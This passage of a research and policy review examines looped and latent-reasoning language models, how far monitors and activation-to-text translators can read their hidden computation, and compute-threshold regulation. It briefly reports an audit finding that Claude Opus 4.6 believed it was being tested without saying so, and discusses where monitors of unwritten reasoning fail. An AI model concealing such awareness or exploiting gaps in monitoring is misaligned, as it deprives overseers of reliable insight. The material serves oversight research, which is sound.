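These measures barely changed on harder problems. The number of times the leading candidate changed per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems, and the share of settled states differed by less than three percentage points. The exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the leading candidate changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers. In most of these models, an overseer could not tell from the loops' activity that a problem was hard.

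### Does Huginn's state settle?

The 98–99% figure for Huginn conflicts with an earlier result. In August 2026, Viakhirev and colleagues reported that Huginn's state never settled when they tested it on 2,585 tokens from seven kinds of task.

The two groups use different criteria for whether the state has settled. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Huginn for 16 loops and measured how far the state moved from the end of each loop to the end of the next. They counted it as settled if the last five moves were, on average, less than a quarter as long as the first five. Viakhirev and colleagues measured the growth of tiny differences between states, as they did in their small networks. In Huginn, each loop multiplied a difference by 1.000, give or take 0.003, while settling requires a factor below about 0.95. They acknowledge that the factor is so close to 1 partly because normalisation keeps the overall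 size of the state constant. They therefore base their verdict on the length of the moves, which should shrink towards zero if the state is approaching a fixed point.

A state can pass the first test and still never stop moving. Suppose its first three moves have lengths of 20, 8 and 4, and every later move has a length of 1. The first five moves average 6.8 and the last five average 1, or 15% as much, so the state counts as settled. But the remaining moves add up to an infinite distance, so the answer could still change.

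Viakhirev and colleagues describe Huginn's state as moving at an undiminished rate, while Olszowiec and colleagues report that the late moves were only 3–15% as long as the early ones in six models, including Huginn. Both could be right if Huginn's moves shrink at first and then keep a constant length, but not if both descriptions cover the early loops.

Other evidence is mixed. Olszowiec and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Blayney and colleagues in which each layer of Huginn's loop converged to its own fixed point. But on a short test of carrying digits in addition, Viakhirev and colleagues found that Huginn's accuracy fell from 69% with eight loops to zero with 32 or more, when it gave the same wrong answer to every question. Something in the state must have changed after loop 8, and a study that stops at loop 16 could miss part of that change.

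I know of no measurement that resolves the conflict.

Measuring how far the state moves at each loop, from loop 1 to loop 128 on the same prompts, would show which description is right. Until then, developers should not assume that a monitor calibrated on Huginn's state at loop 16 will work at loop 64.

### Why late loops hide the algorithm

Even if a state settles, the settled part reveals little about how the model found its answer. For example, two networks could compute running totals for a list of eight numbers in different ways. One adds a number per loop and finishes after eight loops, while the other combines partial sums in parallel and finishes after three. If both run until loop 20, neither network's state changes between loops 15 and 16, and skipping loop 15 has no effect on either. A network that looked up all the totals in one step would give the same results.

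Zhang and colleagues proved that once any looped network reaches a fixed point, skipping loops changes nothing, every loop responds to small disturbances in the same way, and any map of the network's features looks the same from loop to loop. These patterns would appear whatever the network had computed earlier. In a set of 64 small looped networks, all had perfect accuracy at their training lengths, but accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. Skipping a single loop preserved every correct answer in all 50 networks with enough solved examples to test, so the result did not distinguish the networks that generalised from those that failed.

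They instead measure when each part of the answer stabilises. For a solved input of length n, τ(n, i) is the first loop from which the output at position i keeps its final value. When the list in the example grows from 8 to 16 numbers, the largest τ rises from 8 to 16 in the network that adds one number per loop, and from 3 to 4 in the parallel one. With a one-step shortcut, it would not rise. To check the method, Zhang and colleagues trained a network that received only one new token per loop and so had to work in sequence. As expected, τ rose by one loop for each additional token.

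They also tested whether τ reflects the computation itself or only the moment when an answer becomes readable. In two networks, they replaced the state at one position and loop, then let the network continue. The damage spread only to later positions, and positions the network had already solved were immune. The boundary between immune and vulnerable positions moved at the speed the stabilisation times indicated.

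Olszowiec and colleagues made the same kind of measurement on language models when they recorded the models' final choices. But an ordinary question has no adjustable length and no known correct value at every position, so the timing shows when a model chose a token but not which procedure it used. Zhang and colleagues used networks with at most 25 million parameters and did not test Huginn or Ouro.

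The problem with late loops also affects a more encouraging result. Olszowiec and colleagues examined attention heads, the units within a layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. If a head did a different job at each loop, researchers would have to label it separately for each one. In all eight models, the heads in the last layer of the loop kept recognisable roles. However, how much the heads changed was strongly correlated with how far the state moved (0.91–0.99). Heads may therefore look stable at late loops simply because the state is hardly moving, so their stability needs to be tested at early loops.

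### Changing a state to test an explanation

Researchers often test an explanation by altering the state and watching the output, as they did with the Sokoban agent. In a looped model, later loops may undo the alteration. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the stored result at a position the network had already solved, one network restored it almost completely, while three others lost it in at least 95% of cases. An edit may therefore have no effect because the network restored the information, even if that information was important.

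Input recall also affected how models responded when Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the loop's starting state. The three models with recall refused requests and produced broken text about as often as without the noise, even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state. The models without recall collapsed into broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state.

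With noise twice the size of the state, the smaller base Ouro model refused 25% of safety-related requests instead of 73%. Of the 73 answers that were no longer refusals, only 12 followed the harmful request. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 began a chain of thought that never reached an answer. A researcher who edits a state and sees refusals disappear therefore has to read the new answers before concluding that the edit affected refusal itself.

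### Internal states in place of words

Coconut and CODI use a different form of latent reasoning. They feed their final state back in as the next input, instead of a written token, for a fixed number of steps before they answer in words. Both learn from written reasoning. Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with internal states, while CODI trains alongside a model that writes its steps and learns to match that model's state at a key token.

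Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained latent reasoning models based on GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, with six latent steps. They then cut the steps short to see whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models often gave the same answer with no latent steps. Coconut solved 98% of the harder set, compared with 76% for a model trained to answer directly. Because removing the latent steps often didn't change the answer, much of Coconut's advantage may come from its training rather than the extra computation.

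School mathematics problems did require some latent steps. For one problem, whose correct answer is 55, the model answered 85 with no steps or one, 55 with two, 165 with three, and 55 again with four or more. Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated the latent states into vocabulary tokens and searched them for a known correct solution, such as 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When the search included the numbers given in the question, they recovered the solution for 71–93% of the problems the model answered correctly, but for only 24–36% of those it got wrong.

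These states are much more readable than Huginn's, probably because training made them take the place of written steps. But the search needs a reference solution, which an overseer looking for a hidden plan does not have. The low recovery rate for wrong answers also suggests that the method works worst when the model departs from the expected reasoning.

### Translating activations into text

A more general approach trains a language model to describe internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to contain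 information about the activation.

This method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the model is thinking about. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up these findings with independent methods. Such checks are necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. A description could include a plausible but false detail that barely reduces reconstruction accuracy, or convey information through wording that a human reader would misinterpret.

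By December 2026, Anthropic was using monitors in production that rely on translating a model's activations into text. Lindsey writes that this translation is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The translations can provide evidence that is missing from the model's written reasoning, but a model may have a harmful plan even if they show no sign of one.

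Looping adds the problem of choosing which states to translate. A 1,000-token answer with 32 loops per token produces 32,000 end-of-loop states. Translating only the last state for each token takes much less compute, but may miss an intermediate result that appeared at loop 5 and was gone by loop 10.

### What to recheck when the loop count changes

A change in the loop count can invalidate a reading tool even though the model's parameters stay the same. States at loop 8 may be unlike the loop 4 states that a lens or translator was fitted to, and a text translator may still produce fluent descriptions of them. Developers should test each tool at every loop count they offer, using cases where they know what the state should contain, such as a planted hint that demonstrably changes the answer. They also need harmless cases, because a warning threshold that gives few false alarms at four loops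 may give many at eight.

Always reading the same loop does not avoid the problem. Inspecting only loop 4 would reveal most of Ouro's final choices but fewer of Huginn's, which often come several loops later. Reducing the loop count stops computation on the current token earlier, and it also leaves the model with less processed records of all the earlier tokens. The model's state at loop 4 of a four-loop run can therefore differ from its state at loop 4 of a 16-loop run.

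Causal tests also need to be repeated when the model runs for more loops, because the additional loops give it more chances to repair or amplify an edit. Training the model further to use more loops also changes its parameters, so earlier findings about what each layer or head does need to be retested.

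## Rules based on training compute and what could supplement them

Retesting a model at every loop count and token budget costs money, and a company may do it only if a law or its own policy requires it. Many rules on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The computation used in training stays the same however long the model later runs.

### Why laws count training operations

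Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A developer can get a fair estimate of the total before training begins by multiplying the model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that compute thresholds appeal to regulators because models have tended to gain abilities fairly predictably as training compute grew, so a threshold lets regulators cover the few most capable models and leave most of the industry alone.

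Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). In the United States, President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by executive order, but President Trump rescinded the order. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses the same figure together with a revenue threshold.

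Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. If the developer runs every layer twice throughout training, the total doubles and crosses the threshold. If the developer instead trains with one pass and adds the second afterwards, using the 13 billion tokens that UpLoop used on a much smaller model, this would add about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.2% of the total, and the model would stay below the threshold. Loops that a user adds when running the model don't count.

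Some models below the threshold already perform like larger ones. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini by using extra inference in a new way.

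### How much inference can replace training

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme, estimated that if training compute falls by a factor of k, inference compute has to rise by a factor of about k^1.4 for a model to reach the same score. For example, a model with ten times less training compute needs about 25 times more inference compute, since 10^1.4 ≈ 25.

The estimate rests on a single test, GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. These counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, and Ruiloba Portilla does not explain why this differs from 1.4. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI had earlier estimated the increase at one to two orders of magnitude. The table shows how much the choice of rate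 matters.

| Reduction in training compute | Extra inference at 1.16 orders | At 1.4 orders | At 2 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14 times | 25 times | 100 times |
| 100 times | 210 times | 630 times | 10,000 times |
| 1,000 times | 3,000 times | 16,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. This trade-off falls between the first two rates, but the example assumes that performance keeps rising over the whole range.

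The analysis also counts tokens, although a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers scale parameters and training text in equal proportion, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters. Generating twenty-five times as many tokens would then take about eight times as much inference compute. In a looped model, compute per token also depends on the number of loops, so a rate expressed in tokens would miss the compute used by extra loops.

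How much a model gains from extra tokens also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models released on the same day, one of which took nine times as much compute to train as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. A plausible reason is that the smaller model can already handle most steps of an easier task and needs only more attempts or checking. On a harder task, it may lack an ability that extra tokens can't supply.

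Training compute still matters. In the same analysis, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, and scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful but should allow for a jump in ability from inference. However, the evidence for a ceiling comes mostly from exam-style questions and excludes repeated attempts. In AISI's hacking tests, models were still improving at 50 million tokens, which suggests that the ceiling may be much higher for agents.

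### Changing the threshold

The experts who chaired the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI worry that the threshold will soon cover too many models. They wrote the chapter for about 5–15 companies, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They suggest updating the threshold or adding criteria based on what models can do. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover fewer models, but at MIRI's rate, some of the newly excluded models could match those just above it by using 25 times more inference compute.

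Ord describes a two-level threshold that would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to use large inference budgets. This would cover many reasoning models, but regulators would have to decide what counts as such training, which a single threshold doesn't require. The alternative is to regulate models by their measured capabilities. Ord notes that the AI Act already lets the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, designate a model on this basis, while SB 53 does not allow it. But a regulator that relies on measured capabilities has to decide how much computation to use when measuring them.

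### Testing at the budgets people will use

Caparelli Piochi proposes testing for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget a deployed model allows. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown called for curves of performance against compute. Brown also wants companies to update their safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, to account for realistic use with a lot of compute.

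The EU code already contains much of this in general terms. Companies that sign it must avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, using methods such as adjusting test-time compute, and their testing must draw out as much capability as relevant attackers could. They must give their testers enough compute for long runs and repeats. If more inference compute materially changes what a model can do, they must update their risk report. If they made the change themselves, they must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. A developer that raised the default loop count enough to affect the model's abilities would presumably have to finish such an assessment before release.

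The code does not specify a number of tokens, loops or dollars, so one company could stop its tests at 10 million tokens and another at 100 million. Martino Lena argues that decisions about when to stop testing shape a model's safety, yet companies don't have to disclose them as decisions. Lena proposes classifying these choices publicly, which would make them visible without prescribing them. A company could then publish its largest test budget, its reason for stopping there and whether the curve was still rising.

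Company frameworks vary in how much they commit to. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave them a median score of 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The score covers evaluation in general, so it does not show which companies have committed to testing at large inference budgets. Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI write that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. This is easier to test than a model's absolute limit, but the answer depends on whose resources the developer assumes.

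Testing what a model could do with a determined attacker's budget can be prohibitively expensive. The EU code's rules on protecting stored parameters from theft describe a hostile group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. At the average price in AISI's hacking tests, $10 for 50 million tokens, $1 million would buy 5 trillion tokens. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 tasks with that budget would cost $355 million. Long runs also take time, which extra money cannot always reduce, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

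A tester therefore has to stop earlier and estimate the rest of the curve. Under the code, companies must leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate a model. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, that is a reason to widen the margin.

Falling prices will help both testers and attackers. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a common index of AI ability fell by a median factor of 73 per year, though other ways of averaging gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Much of that fall comes from new models, so the cost of running any one model probably falls more slowly.

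### Declaring an inference limit

Caparelli Piochi also proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select for one call to the model. Auditors could check this limit against signed technical specifications and logs. Testers would know the maximum budget, and an increase in it would be a clear signal to test again.

A limit per call does little to restrain an agent, which may call the model hundreds of times. If the limit is 100,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes 500 calls can use 50 million tokens. A limit per task would be tighter, but a user could save the agent's progress and continue in a new session. For a looped model, the declaration would also need to include the loop counts that customers can select and the range of early-exit thresholds.

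The same proposal includes keeping full records of written reasoning in high-risk uses and letting auditors inspect them on request. Developers would also have to disclose any latent reasoning or training methods that make these records less faithful.

### Rules for systems, companies and cloud providers

Goemans and colleagues argue that testing a model before release will miss more and more of what people can do with it. Besides inference, they list gains from the system around the model, such as tools and teams of agents, and gains from restricted assets, such as classified data that the developer never had. These gains can combine. For example, an agent that looks for security flaws benefits both from tools for examining code and from enough inference to try many attacks.

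One proposal is to place some responsibility on companies that build systems on top of models. Most of these systems, such as language-learning apps, add nothing dangerous. But if a coding agent is far more capable than the model inside it, the company that built the agent is in the best position to test it. It is hard to find the few systems that matter among so many.

Rules could also apply to a developer as an organisation. A company might have to do an extra review before offering a model with extended reasoning, whatever its training compute. Goemans and colleagues warn that such requirements can turn into paperwork and favour established firms.

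A third possibility is to watch for misuse at the cloud companies that rent out computing power. A sudden rise in inference is weak evidence of misuse, because legitimate customers also run large jobs. Combined with an automated warning about the content, it might justify inspecting selected records. This monitoring raises legal and privacy problems and may not be commercially viable at the necessary scale.

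One objection to the whole approach is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do, and most impressive systems use leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept that models still need to be tested. But they argue that as extra inference and better tools make weaker models more useful, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models.

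### Disclosing how much reasoning can stay unwritten

Counting tokens, calls or dollars doesn't show how much computation a model can do between written tokens. Hashim recounts that the public learned of Astra's reported looping from the press. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports monitorability tests, but only for the settings the testers used. A description of the architecture could show how much unwritten computation other settings would allow.

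Under the EU code, companies send the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report must include a high-level description of the architecture and how it differs from the company's other models, and any information the office needs to understand material changes in risk. The code's examples include a summary of a new architecture that materially improves efficiency or ability, and a chain of thought that people find harder to read. Constantin points out that a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the code turns this request into a report filed with the AI Office.

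The code is voluntary, and following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the act. Only an official standard could do that, and the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. The public sees less than the AI Office because companies publish at most a summary with sensitive details removed.

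The code does not mention loop counts or opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation between readable points. A company could describe its model as a looped transformer without revealing whether the hidden computation grows with the text. To show whether it does, the report would need to give the depth for a single token and for a long answer, and explain whether the first loop on the next token can use records from later loops. It should also list the training, default and maximum loop counts.

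Companies may object that this would reveal trade secrets. Reporting confidentially to the AI Office would reduce that concern, and the public version could give depth as a multiple of a known model's, as Sheffield and colleagues suggest. A stronger objection is that depth is only an upper limit. To address this, a developer could also report tests of silent reasoning like those of Pachocki and colleagues. Tests of the finished model would still be needed, because the decline in monitorability that AISI reported may have other causes.

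### When anyone can download the parameters

Once a company releases a model's parameters, other people can run their own copies, and the company can no longer limit the loops or tokens those copies use, log their use or withdraw access to them.

| Measure | Effect after release | Cost at the largest budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Still identifies the original model, but not later gains | None |
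| Tests at the maximum budget | No fixed maximum; testers must estimate what users can spend | High, mostly before release |
| Declared inference limit | Advice that users can ignore | Low, apart from tests at the limit |
| Rules for systems and companies | Reach businesses, but few private users | Shared with system builders |
| Cloud monitoring | Misses people with their own hardware | Depends on how much providers inspect |
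| Architecture disclosure | Anyone can check it, but users can add loops | Low |

For released models, Caparelli Piochi replaces the declared limit with disclosure in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. The card could list the loop counts and token budgets the developer tested, so that others know which settings the evidence covers. It could not prevent anyone from exceeding those settings, and it would not cover versions that users retrain to loop more.

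Ord expects large inference budgets to make released models less useful for large-scale misuse, because each user must pay for the computation. But someone who needs only a few answers, for example about making a biological weapon, can spend a lot on each.

For looped models, the range of loop counts to test may be easier to bound than the range of tokens. The larger Ouro Thinking model becomes much less accurate well beyond its trained loop count, so a tester could find where accuracy peaks by trying a few extra loop counts. But further training could move that peak.

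Under the EU code, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. A recall cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded. The code's examples of safeguards include giving access in stages and initially withholding the parameters. Before releasing the parameters, a developer could test the model with larger compute budgets while it can still limit how long the model runs.
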